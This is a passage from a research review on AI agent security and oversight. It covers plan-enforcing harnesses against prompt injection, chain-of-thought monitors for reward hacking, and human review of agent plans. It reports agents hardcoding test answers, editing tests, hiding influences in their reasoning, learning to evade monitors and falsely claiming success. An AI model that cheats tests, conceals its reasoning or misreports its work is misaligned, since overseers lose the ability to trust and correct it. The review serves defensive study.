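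The researchers also wrote 17 tasks each for the retail and airline settings in which a customer pushes for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. Unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29.4% of the retail cases and 11.8% of the airline cases, but with Agent-C it did so in none of them. The main drawback was speed, as Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on ordinary tasks with Agent-C, 44% longer than the 333 seconds it took without it.

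Later systems develop the same idea. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use rules written in temporal logic both to score finished runs and to block calls before they run. Nguyen, in *VerAct*, has a language model propose actions and a symbolic program check them. Agents succeeded in 80.1% of 28,080 episodes without breaking a single constraint. When language models did the checking, performance fell by 41%, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. (The harness that Bobadilla and colleagues built is less strict, because it imposes no order on the commands.)

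### A wrong plan is just as binding

Enforcement does not improve the plan. If the assistant had misread the request and put the wrong John in the plan, the harness would send him the summary and refuse a later attempt to use the right address. Errors carried over in the same way when Somov and colleagues had a tool compute the answers.

Ordinary mistakes also caused most of the failures in a sample of 48 failed runs from the Trident experiments. Trident keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but the researchers found only one run that failed because the planner needed that text. In 27 runs the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the model reading the data answered incorrectly or the planner stopped early.

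Rules have the same limitation. Agent-C blocks legitimate work if a rule wrongly forbids it, and it cannot enforce a requirement the developer left out. Writing the rules may become easier, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's written policy into rules that gave Qwen3-8B the same scores as the handwritten ones, but it added some unnecessary checks.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

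If the user instead asks the assistant to "take care of whatever Alice's email asks for", the assistant cannot list its actions before reading the email. Coding agents often face the same problem. If the plan permits edits only to `dates.py` but the fault is in another file, the harness will refuse the correct repair. Xiang and colleagues note that even a harmless error, such as a missing software package, can stop an agent that is not allowed to change its plan.

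Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a new plan along the way. *Trident* uses a broader definition and counts 20 tasks whose actions depend on the data. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. In these tasks the agent also has to follow some instructions it finds, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

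CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models tested. No attack succeeded either, but the same would be true of an agent that did nothing. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks when there was no attack, and 37.8% of attacks on it succeeded. DRIFT, a system that plans first but can approve departures from the plan, completed 30.0% and let through 0.8% of attacks. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the test does not show how much user approval would have helped.

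The Trident researchers built another benchmark, ReplanInject, with 45 tasks. In 43 of them, untrusted content determines part of the plan. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed.

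### Replanning within limits

Letting the agent revise its plan would make many of these tasks possible. But if the model that revises the plan reads the email, a hidden instruction can influence the revision, which a fixed plan prevents. Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents still need to replan, and that the system should strictly limit what the deciding model can see and decide.

Trident applies this principle with three models. The planner never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no tools. The third writes the permissions for the task from the user's request before any model reads the email.

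In one example, the user's manager has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to carry out the email's request and pay from the team account. The planner can send the second model only questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is there an invoice?" can convey one bit of information. The answer to "Which of our three vendors sent it?" can convey log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. The planner can use the invoice amount and the drafted reply in an action but cannot read them.

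After these answers, the planner can add a payment that was not in any initial plan. The harness takes the account number from the company's own records, caps the payment at $5,000 and allows only one. If a hidden line supplies a different account number, the harness refuses the payment. A second payment to the approved account would go to the user for a decision.

An administrator sets a limit of β bits for answers and σ bits for feedback on whether actions succeeded. The researchers gave a machine-checked proof that, if everything else stays the same, an attacker can then produce at most 2<sup>β+σ</sup> different sequences of visible actions and replies. With both limits at zero, the attacker cannot change the sequence.

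For realistic tasks, this guarantee is weak on its own. The median run used 19–26 bits for answers and 5–10 for feedback, depending on the model, and 24 bits would allow almost 17 million sequences. The researchers set the limits too high to have an effect in the main tests, so the measured security came from the sealed text, the permissions and the user's approvals. They estimated that capping each budget at 32 bits would have reduced the share of tasks GPT-4.1 completed from 54.2% to 49.0%.

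The table compares how the designs perform under attack on ReplanInject with GPT-4.1. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted values from the planner. In Progent, a model writes permissions for the task and updates them as results arrive. For designs that ask for approval, the attack figures are based on the assumption that the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action.

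| Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.013 |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | $0.063 |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | $0.032 |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 0.0% | $0.038 |
| Progent | 35.4% | 11.9% | about $0.027 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 0.0% | $0.102 |

Trident completed the most tasks but cost almost eight times as much as the unrestricted agent. The ranking depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of tasks and Trident 64.4%.

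Both systems rely on a careful user for their perfect security scores. If the user had approved every request, 4.1% of attacks on Trident with GPT-4.1 and 6.5% of attacks on FIDES would have succeeded. Trident asked for approval about once per run, usually for an action that the task required. Across the four models tested, only 6–9% of its requests showed the attacker's action.

The hardest tasks for Trident were the 18 in which untrusted content determines which actions to take. Trident completed 22–41% of them under attack, depending on the model. These tasks accounted for 148 of the 175 attacks that would have succeeded if the user had approved everything. In such a task, the attacker's request can look like one more item on a legitimate list, and Trident relies on the user to recognize and reject it.

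## Tests of monitors that read plans and stated reasons

A harness can block an action that isn't in the plan, but it can't block an unwanted action that looks like a planned step. For example, if the plan permits edits to `dates.py`, the agent can fix `parse_date` or hardcode the expected answer for the one input in the failing test. Developers need a monitor to tell these edits apart, and they often hope that requiring the agent to state a plan or reason will make monitoring easier.

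### What a stated reason adds to the actions

A fair test compares how many cheats a monitor catches from the actions alone with how many it catches when it also reads the stated plan or reasons. The false-alarm rate has to be the same in both cases, because a monitor can catch every cheat by flagging every run.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues compared two kinds of monitor in an influential early paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). According to Ghosh's *Truthgate* (2026), a monitor that read the agent's chain of thought caught 95% of cases of two recurring coding cheats, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%.

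*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compared detection of cheating at a fixed false-alarm rate. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass a task's automatic tests without doing the task. This produced 3,632 successful cheats on 331 tasks, which they compared with 2,352 honest runs. GPT-5.4 then gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

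| What the monitor read in the cheating runs | Cheats caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions, results and original reasoning | 82% | 0.97 |
| The same, with mentions of cheating rewritten | 62% | 0.95 |
| Actions and results only | 44% | 0.92 |

Access to the reasoning nearly doubled the number of cheats caught, and about half of that gain depended on explicit mentions of cheating. AUROC barely reflects the difference because it averages over all thresholds.

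The 82% is probably too high for agents that cheat unprompted. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that the original reasoning still refers to the instruction to cheat. The honest runs also have the same average suspicion score in all three rows, which suggests that Bercovich and colleagues removed the commentary only from the cheating runs. A fairer test would also remove it from the honest runs.

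False alarms matter because cheating is usually rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are cheats and a monitor flags 5% of the honest runs, raising 495 false alarms. If the monitor can read the original reasoning, it also catches 82 cheats, so about one flag in seven is correct. If it sees only the actions, it catches 44, and about one flag in twelve is correct.

Access to an agent's reasoning helps monitors most when the agent's actions leave little evidence. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that this access improved detection when an agent's reasoning mentioned a hidden side task that its tool calls did not reveal. The paper's monitors still relied mainly on actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful.

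Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derived a limit on how much reasoning can help. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the written reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the property the monitor wants to detect, such as whether the code cheats. The limit concerns δ, the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading *Z* as well as *X*:

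0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

Here *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known. If it is 0.02 in natural-logarithm units, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

Reasoning can also be informative about the output without helping the monitor:

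*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

If the stated reason is "Edit dates.py", it shows which file will change but not whether the change is honest. All of its information then falls in the last term, so it doesn't help the monitor.

The limit compares reading the reasoning with reading only the prompt. A monitor of actions also sees the output. In this model, *Y* depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that sees both gains nothing from the reasoning. Real monitors read code imperfectly, and a stated reason can still help them notice what they would have missed. It can also help before the action runs, or when the question is about motive.

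### EPISTEME: a type and a reason for every command

EPISTEME, the system that Bobadilla and colleagues built in November 2026, tests compulsory reasons most directly. The agent cannot run a shell command without a written reason and one of seven types:

- `collect-info`: look at something without changing it.
- `test-hypothesis`: run an experiment to confirm or refute a belief.
- `verify`: repeat a known check on finished work.
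- `setup`: prepare the environment.
- `change-state`: make a lasting change that is part of the result.
- `revert`: undo an earlier change that proved wrong.
- `cleanup`: remove temporary files that the agent created.

The first three types are read-only. After each command, the harness checks which files changed and compares the changes with the declared type. It reports a contradiction if, for example, a read-only command changed a file or a `revert` touched a file that no earlier `change-state` had altered. If the agent labels the `sed` command that disables line 22 of `test.py` as `test-hypothesis`, the changed file shows that the label is false. The harness records all this in a journal the agent cannot edit.

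The harness can also flag any change to a protected file, such as a test, regardless of the type the agent declared. The separate tools for writing and editing files require the agent to give a reason but not a type. The harness labels these changes `change-state` itself, so the label can't conflict with a type declared by the agent.

The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). In each task, the tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The right response is to report the faulty test. In one set of 103 tasks, each task has a single test that expects a wrong value. In the other set of 103, each task has two tests that expect different values for the same input.

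Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3 completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. They altered the tests in 16 of these runs and tailored the code to the faulty test in 33. The harness recorded its findings without blocking anything.

| Model | Cheating runs | Reason admitted the cheat | Type contradicted | Exposed by either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 14 | 1 | 14 (78%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 31 | 30 | 2 | 30 (97%) |
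| Both | 49 | 44 | 3 | 44 (90%) |

Two people independently judged whether the agent admitted the cheat in each stated reason, and they agreed on 46 of the 49 runs. One agent wrote that it would "Replace the incorrect formula with a hardcoded lookup table of expected values".

The free-text reasons exposed every cheating run that was detected. The typed field was false in three runs, but the agent had also admitted the cheat in each of them, so the type exposed no further runs. One cause is that every agent that tailored its code did so through a file tool, which asks for no type. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring a type there too, but this would probably add little. The types only separate reading from writing, and code written to satisfy a faulty test is a lasting change to the result, so `change-state` would be a true label for it, as it would for an honest edit.

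In five runs, the agent's stated reasons did not reveal what it had done. In three of them, it edited a test and only described the problem, as in "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." In the other two, it changed the implementation and gave a general reason. One of those implementations hard-coded the answers to three test inputs. Comparing the files will show an edited test even without a declaration from the agent.

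Bobadilla and colleagues first identified the cheating runs and the calls that carried out each cheat, and then checked whether the agents admitted it in their stated reasons, so the 90% is not a detection rate like those in *Terminal Wrench*. A monitor in ordinary use would have to find the admission itself, in runs of up to 144 calls. Open admissions of cheating are also the easiest case for any monitor. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the other 351 runs. All the runs had the required fields, so the agents might have made the same admissions in their ordinary text without them.

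### The same cheating without required fields

Monitors have done about as well on similar tasks when the AI did not have to give reasons. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on single-function tasks from the collection that Bobadilla and colleagues used. On larger repairs involving several files, the same kind of monitor caught only 42–65%. Requiring reasons might help more on these repairs, because the code is harder to judge, but Bobadilla and colleagues did not test them.

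Ghosh also used the single-function tasks and did measure false alarms. The agents, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, cheated in 55 runs, each time by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. After each run, Ghosh asked the agent for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. A Sonnet 5.5 judge then looked for cheating in different parts of the evidence.

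| Detector | Cheats caught, of 55 | Honest runs flagged, of 202 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with the full record | 55 | 5 |
| Judge with the final report only | 55 | 5 |
| Judge with the report and a list of changed files | 55 | 4 |
| Fixed rules applied to actions and files | 27 | 5 |

The full record may have included the final report, so the first two rows do not cleanly compare actions with statements. They do show that a short report was enough on these tasks. The fixed rules missed many special cases because the code did not contain the test's literal values. In one case, the agent added a rule covering all inputs made up of zeros.

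All 55 reports written on request named the special case, but Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it in the text they wrote unprompted during their 52 cheating runs. The request was an open question with no types or named fields, so these results support asking for an account of the work more than they support any particular format.

Asking an agent for reasons may also change what it does. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded." to the prompt, Sonnet's cheating fell from 22 to 6 of 60 tasks. A plain instruction not to special-case tests reduced it to 1. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person, which cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of repairs from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Requiring agents to give reasons could similarly discourage cheating or let them report a problem instead of cheating. The EPISTEME experiment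 cannot show whether this happens because it had no group that worked without the fields.

### Forms for reporting misbehaviour

The agents in Ghosh's study answered the question after they had finished. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour while they worked. The tool's form has six required fields, including the type of misbehaviour, its severity, a quotation as evidence and the reason for choosing an AI or human monitor.

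Four open-weight models worked on problems that could lead them to follow a misleading hint, use a leaked answer or tailor advice to a user's age or other personal attribute. GPT-5 read each session and judged whether the model should have reported itself. The models did so in about 16% of the cases that warranted it when reporting was optional. When their evaluation depended on using the reporting tool, they filed about 47% more reports than there were cases to report.

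The models usually named the type of misbehaviour correctly, though gpt-oss-120b often confused using a leaked answer with following a user's hint. The severity field was almost useless, because the models marked as low 474 of the 478 reported cases that GPT-5 rated medium or high. The study defined "low" as misbehaviour that had not affected the output, so these labels were factually false.

The models Golchin and Wetter tested reported some high-severity misbehaviour but labelled it as minor, although the paper concludes that models never report it. A monitor that read every report would find these cases, but one that sorted the reports by severity and read only the most serious would miss nearly all of them. The structured severity field would then make detection worse.

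### Influences that never reach the text

A monitor can use a stated reason only if the reason mentions what influenced the decision. Duzan and Stickland tested cases where it doesn't in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (August 2026). They recorded a model's usual choice, such as which of two airlines to book. They then added an irrelevant detail that pushed the model toward the other option, such as a passing remark about an airline's labour practices.

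In a matched version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning for signs that the detail had influenced the model. Its task was easier than a real monitor's because it was given the exact detail to look for. The table shows averages over seven reasoning models and includes only cases in which the model's behaviour changed.

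| Task | Told to act on the detail and hide it | Detail left implicit | Implicit, with a prompt to stay on topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% | not tested |
| Choice of coding library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

In the multiple-choice task, the influence was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier examples. The 5% figure for this task excludes Grok 3 Mini, whose reasoning revealed the influence in 75% of cases.

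The models were easier to catch when they were told to hide something, because they tended to mention the instructions in their reasoning. Many tests of monitors use such instructions, so they may make monitoring look more reliable than it is.

The last column is the most relevant to structured plans. For everyday choices, the added prompt instructed the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price, timing, convenience and features. The models switched options almost as often as before, but they mentioned the real influence much less in their reasoning. A schema with one field for each of those factors could have the same effect, since it would have no field for the irrelevant influence. This is a prediction, because Duzan and Stickland tested prompts, not schemas.

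A high detection rate is of little use if the monitor also flags many clean cases, so Duzan and Stickland also report g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the detection rate by the share of clean cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of clean cases would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With implicit details, the scores were 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for multiple-choice questions and 0.81 for coding. Guan and colleagues had found scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 in a broader set of tests.

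Detection improved when the model needed written reasoning to make use of the detail. In these versions, the prompt did not state that the airline's parent company had underpaid its staff. It scattered a chain of facts about licences and contractors that the model had to connect. Detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51% for the details that the researchers could rewrite this way. Most models needed to write out their reasoning once the chain had six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen. More capable models may therefore be able to act on more without writing it down. (For the Claude models, the monitor saw only a summary of the reasoning.)

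### Rewards that conflict with the instructions

Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. For *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026), Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models with rewards that contradicted the task. One task set a word limit but rewarded longer answers. Another required a fair comparison of two equally good responses but rewarded preferring the one from Gemini. The third required correct code but rewarded solutions that passed only some of the tests. Matching control models received the correct rewards.

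The models trained with bad rewards showed the unwanted behavior in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read the prompt, the intended goal and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. For example, models reasoned about staying within a word limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. Some models' reasoning on coding problems shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Nobody had rewarded or punished the reasoning itself.

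The monitor had no access to the final output, so the result is about reading the reasoning as a substitute for checking what the model did. A word counter run on the outputs would catch every overlong answer. The preference for Gemini would be harder to spot from a single output, and the reasoning almost never mentioned that preference.

Yan and Hewitt then had another model compare high- and low-reward outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. In a new round of training, they put this description in the prompt for half of the model's attempts at each question. They trained the model on those attempts with the description removed, so that it learned to mention the reward in its reasoning unprompted. Detection rose from 18% to 85%. False alarms also rose, most of all in the comparison task, where the monitor flagged correctly trained control models that wrote about aiming for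 a tie. The average g-mean² for predicting unwanted outputs therefore rose less, from 0.13 to 0.37.

Rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfies a monitor is riskier. According to Ghosh, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained too hard against a monitor learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Anwar and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small Qwen model on difficult mathematics. The scoring program accepted any negative number as correct, and a monitor penalized reasoning that showed signs of exploiting this. The model learned to write mathematics that looked genuine while still giving the false answer. Also rewarding the model for reasoning that made its output more predictable reduced the problem. Training an agent to produce plans that reviewers like could create the same pressure.

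Yong, Arnav and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* that asking models for more explicit reasoning generally improved detection by monitors.

### Full marks without a consistency check

A developer might try to screen plans by scoring how clear and complete they are. In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues presented a metric that does this for reasoning. It covers legibility (how easily the user can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains every step needed to reach the output). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score five models' correct answers on hard benchmarks. Legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100% of full marks, and coverage from 95% to 99%.

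Neither score measures whether the text agrees with the answer. Raters using the coverage scale are instructed not to deduct marks merely because part of the text contradicts the answer. Suppose a model reasons clearly and correctly to option B, ends with "I will answer C", and then answers B. The text would get full marks on both scales because it is easy to follow and contains every step needed to reach B, but a monitor that relied on the stated decision would wrongly predict C.

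Emmons and colleagues designed the metric this way to give early warning that a model's reasoning was becoming unreadable or moving out of the text. They state that catching a model that plans a safe response and then produces a harmful one requires a separate test. They also scored only correct answers, which excludes most of the failures a monitor looks for. High scores mean that a monitor would have something to read, but the agent may still not do what the text describes.

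### Searchable claims and convincing forms

The argument for structure is that it turns a long transcript into claims that software can find and test. A program can list every command labelled read-only and check whether any file changed, which it could not do reliably with loose prose. The decision tags in Wang's poker study also made the models' stated moves much easier to identify. EPISTEME shows that such checks work, since it proved three declarations false without relying on anyone's judgement. However, the claims a program can test are often not the ones that matter. For example, a program can easily check whether a command changed a file, but it would struggle to check whether a change to the code is an honest repair.

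The argument against structure is that a completed form looks accurate whether or not it is. Ghosh observed a simple case in a later experiment that required a written report. In 5 of 40 runs, Sonnet's first command wrote both the code and a report stating that the tests passed, before it had run any tests. The tests then failed, and Sonnet corrected all five reports before it finished. A monitor that read only the first version would have accepted the claim that the tests passed when none had been run.

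*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that announced success when the state of the task showed failure. Such cases accounted for 45–48% of failures in some customer-service settings, but only 3% in another. Language-model judges detected them poorly on these tasks, with an AUROC that never exceeded 0.65 across five judges and five prompts, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. For important work, the paper recommends comparing the agent's record directly with the state of the environment.

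These results support the warning about unchecked claims, but they do not show that adding a form makes a monitor worse. The closest evidence suggests the opposite. In *Terminal Wrench*, the judge caught 62% of cheats when it read reasoning from which the researchers had removed every open mention of cheating, and 44% when it read no reasoning. Even this edited reasoning helped the judge, perhaps because it explained what the commands were for. But the researchers had edited it to hide the cheating, not to persuade the judge that the work was honest, and a form filled in by an agent trying to get its work approved might do both.

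## People who review plans, and records from deployed agents

Many declared plans go to a person for approval before the agent acts. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode for this purpose. The agent first reads the relevant files, looks for other code that depends on them, and runs commands to trace how data moves through the program. It then writes a plan that describes which files it intends to change and how. The developer can approve the plan, ask for revisions in the chat or, in some products, edit it directly. Tools such as GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro split the plan into a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and the developer reviews each document before the agent writes the next.

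The agent starts work once a person approves its plan, but it is usually not required to follow the plan after that. A review therefore helps only if the person notices what is wrong with the plan and the agent then follows the corrected version.

### How closely people read plans

For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans they receive from agents. Six of them skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but checked the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. Another said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional networks,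 so the interviews show that shallow review happens but not how common it is.

Skimming a plan does little harm if someone later checks the code carefully. But one interviewee barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. Felder and colleagues cite another set of interviews, by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in which experienced developers sometimes assumed the agent had followed its plan, so they reviewed less of the code. That assumption is risky because Oota and colleagues found that agents often departed from their own plans.

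Even a careful reader can miss a flaw that depends on information outside the plan. One interviewee described a plan that relied on a connection between two systems. A network restriction blocked the connection, but the only record of the restriction was deep in another team's wiki.

### Whether people notice a flawed plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people recruited online. An assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo planned six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct each action as it came up, do both, or do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

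The table covers the 63 people who could not change anything. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5. The share of people who trusted each plan is calculated from the study's published scores.

| Task | Plan rating | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
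| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while success ranged from 0% to 98%. The two groups that could not edit plans trusted flawed and sound plans equally often, 87% of the time. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans attract misplaced trust. Their measure counts trust in any flawed plan as misplaced, even though the question was about the outcome. By that standard, people were wrong to trust the credit card plan, which usually worked, and right to trust the Japan plan, although the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. The table therefore supports the broader conclusion that people could not predict success from reading the plan. Oota and colleagues found the same weakness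 in a model that scored plans before the agents ran them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes. That would make flawed plans rarer without making people better at recognizing them.

Letting people request a revision may make them less critical. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. When people could have the model rewrite part of a plan, their average trust was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 without that option. They judged an average of 1.38 of two plans correctly with the option, compared with 1.52 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results only justify further study.

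People did better when the system explained what was wrong with a plan, scoring 1.76 out of 2. But the explanation also told them whether the plan was correct before they accepted or rejected it, and they still made the wrong choice about 12% of the time.

### What people change when they can edit a plan

In the study by He and colleagues, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. Their edits lowered the average rating of the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, success fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. This matters because Liu and colleagues found that an agent can perform worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

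Editing did improve the currency plan. The original put two trades into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them because the software turned each step into a single action. Some participants split the step, which raised the success rate from 0% to 10–13%. Correcting actions during execution was more useful for the trip to Japan, where success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. At that stage, people could see that the itinerary was wrong, which they couldn't tell from the plan.

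People who edited plans reported more mental effort and felt less confident about the plans than people who could not edit them.

Felder and colleagues tried to make editing easier with Waypoint, an extension for a popular code editor that requires the agent to write its plan in a fixed structure. The agent must list its assumptions and give the evidence for each, explain important decisions and the options it rejected, and end each phase with pass-or-fail checks. Details that only the agent needs stay collapsed. A developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a check, and the agent then produces a new version.

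Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with an ordinary plan mode. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The features were for a bookmark manager whose code none of the developers had seen.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
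| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to the software's behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed alone, from 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |

With Waypoint, developers spent less effort making the plan readable and more on what the software should do. They also felt more in control. After the sessions, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly between the two systems. A quiz that short could have missed a real improvement.

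Reviewers remained selective with both systems, and in seven of the 32 sessions they made no comment or request. The researchers did not plant faults in the plans, so the study cannot show whether Waypoint helps people catch more of them.

### Whether the code keeps the reviewer's conditions

The researchers then had agents implement all 32 accepted plans without human help. They traced 51 of the developers' requests that had made it into the plans, such as a 30-day limit for keeping deleted bookmarks. The code or the agent's recorded actions fulfilled 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans (94%) and 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans (61%).

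Six of the seven broken commitments in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivery in small stages. One developer had asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original request. The agent included this step when it restated the plan but never carried it out. In the seventh case, the developer wanted a shared module so that the agent would not have to change 83 places in the code individually. The agent created the module, used it in one place and edited the others one by one.

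Waypoint's better record may come more from its instructions for implementation than from the reviewed plan. Waypoint instructs the agent to run each check, record the evidence and give a reason for overriding any check that fails. The ordinary plan modes had no such instructions. The two sets of requests also differed in size and content, so Felder and colleagues report the counts without a statistical comparison.

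All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, as did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan, so these tests could not show a benefit from planning. The tests also missed serious problems in one implementation from an ordinary plan, where the agent had skipped the planned changes to the web and mobile versions and left errors that an automatic type check detected. Comparing the code with an accepted plan can therefore reveal missing work that tests overlook.

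The additional checking made implementation slower and more expensive. Implementation took an average of 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 with Waypoint, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 without it.

### Faster checking and greater confidence

A reviewer can also check an agent's work after it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how the display affects this kind of review. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

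In the first study, people used the ordinary display to work with the agent, and 16 of 31 completed attempts at the set tasks ended with a wrong result. One task was to compare the costs of aquarium passes and daily tickets. The agent guessed the price for a child in six runs, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed that process most prominently.

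For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the actions and screenshots behind each item. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary display for four and the new one for the other four. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

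The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came from correct answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Those who missed an error were more confident in their mistaken judgment with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 instead of 3.64.

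The new display's green check marks may explain the extra confidence. They appeared beside every requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even when the record was false, so the agent's own claims looked verified to reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test the display without check marks. With 12 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

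### Approving actions one at a time

A person can approve individual actions just before the agent takes them, instead of approving a whole plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three versions of this arrangement with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them.

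In the first group, people approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. In the third, people set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Unrequested action | Approved, person decides everything | Approved, model screens first | Approved, person's own rules |
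| --- | --- | --- | --- |
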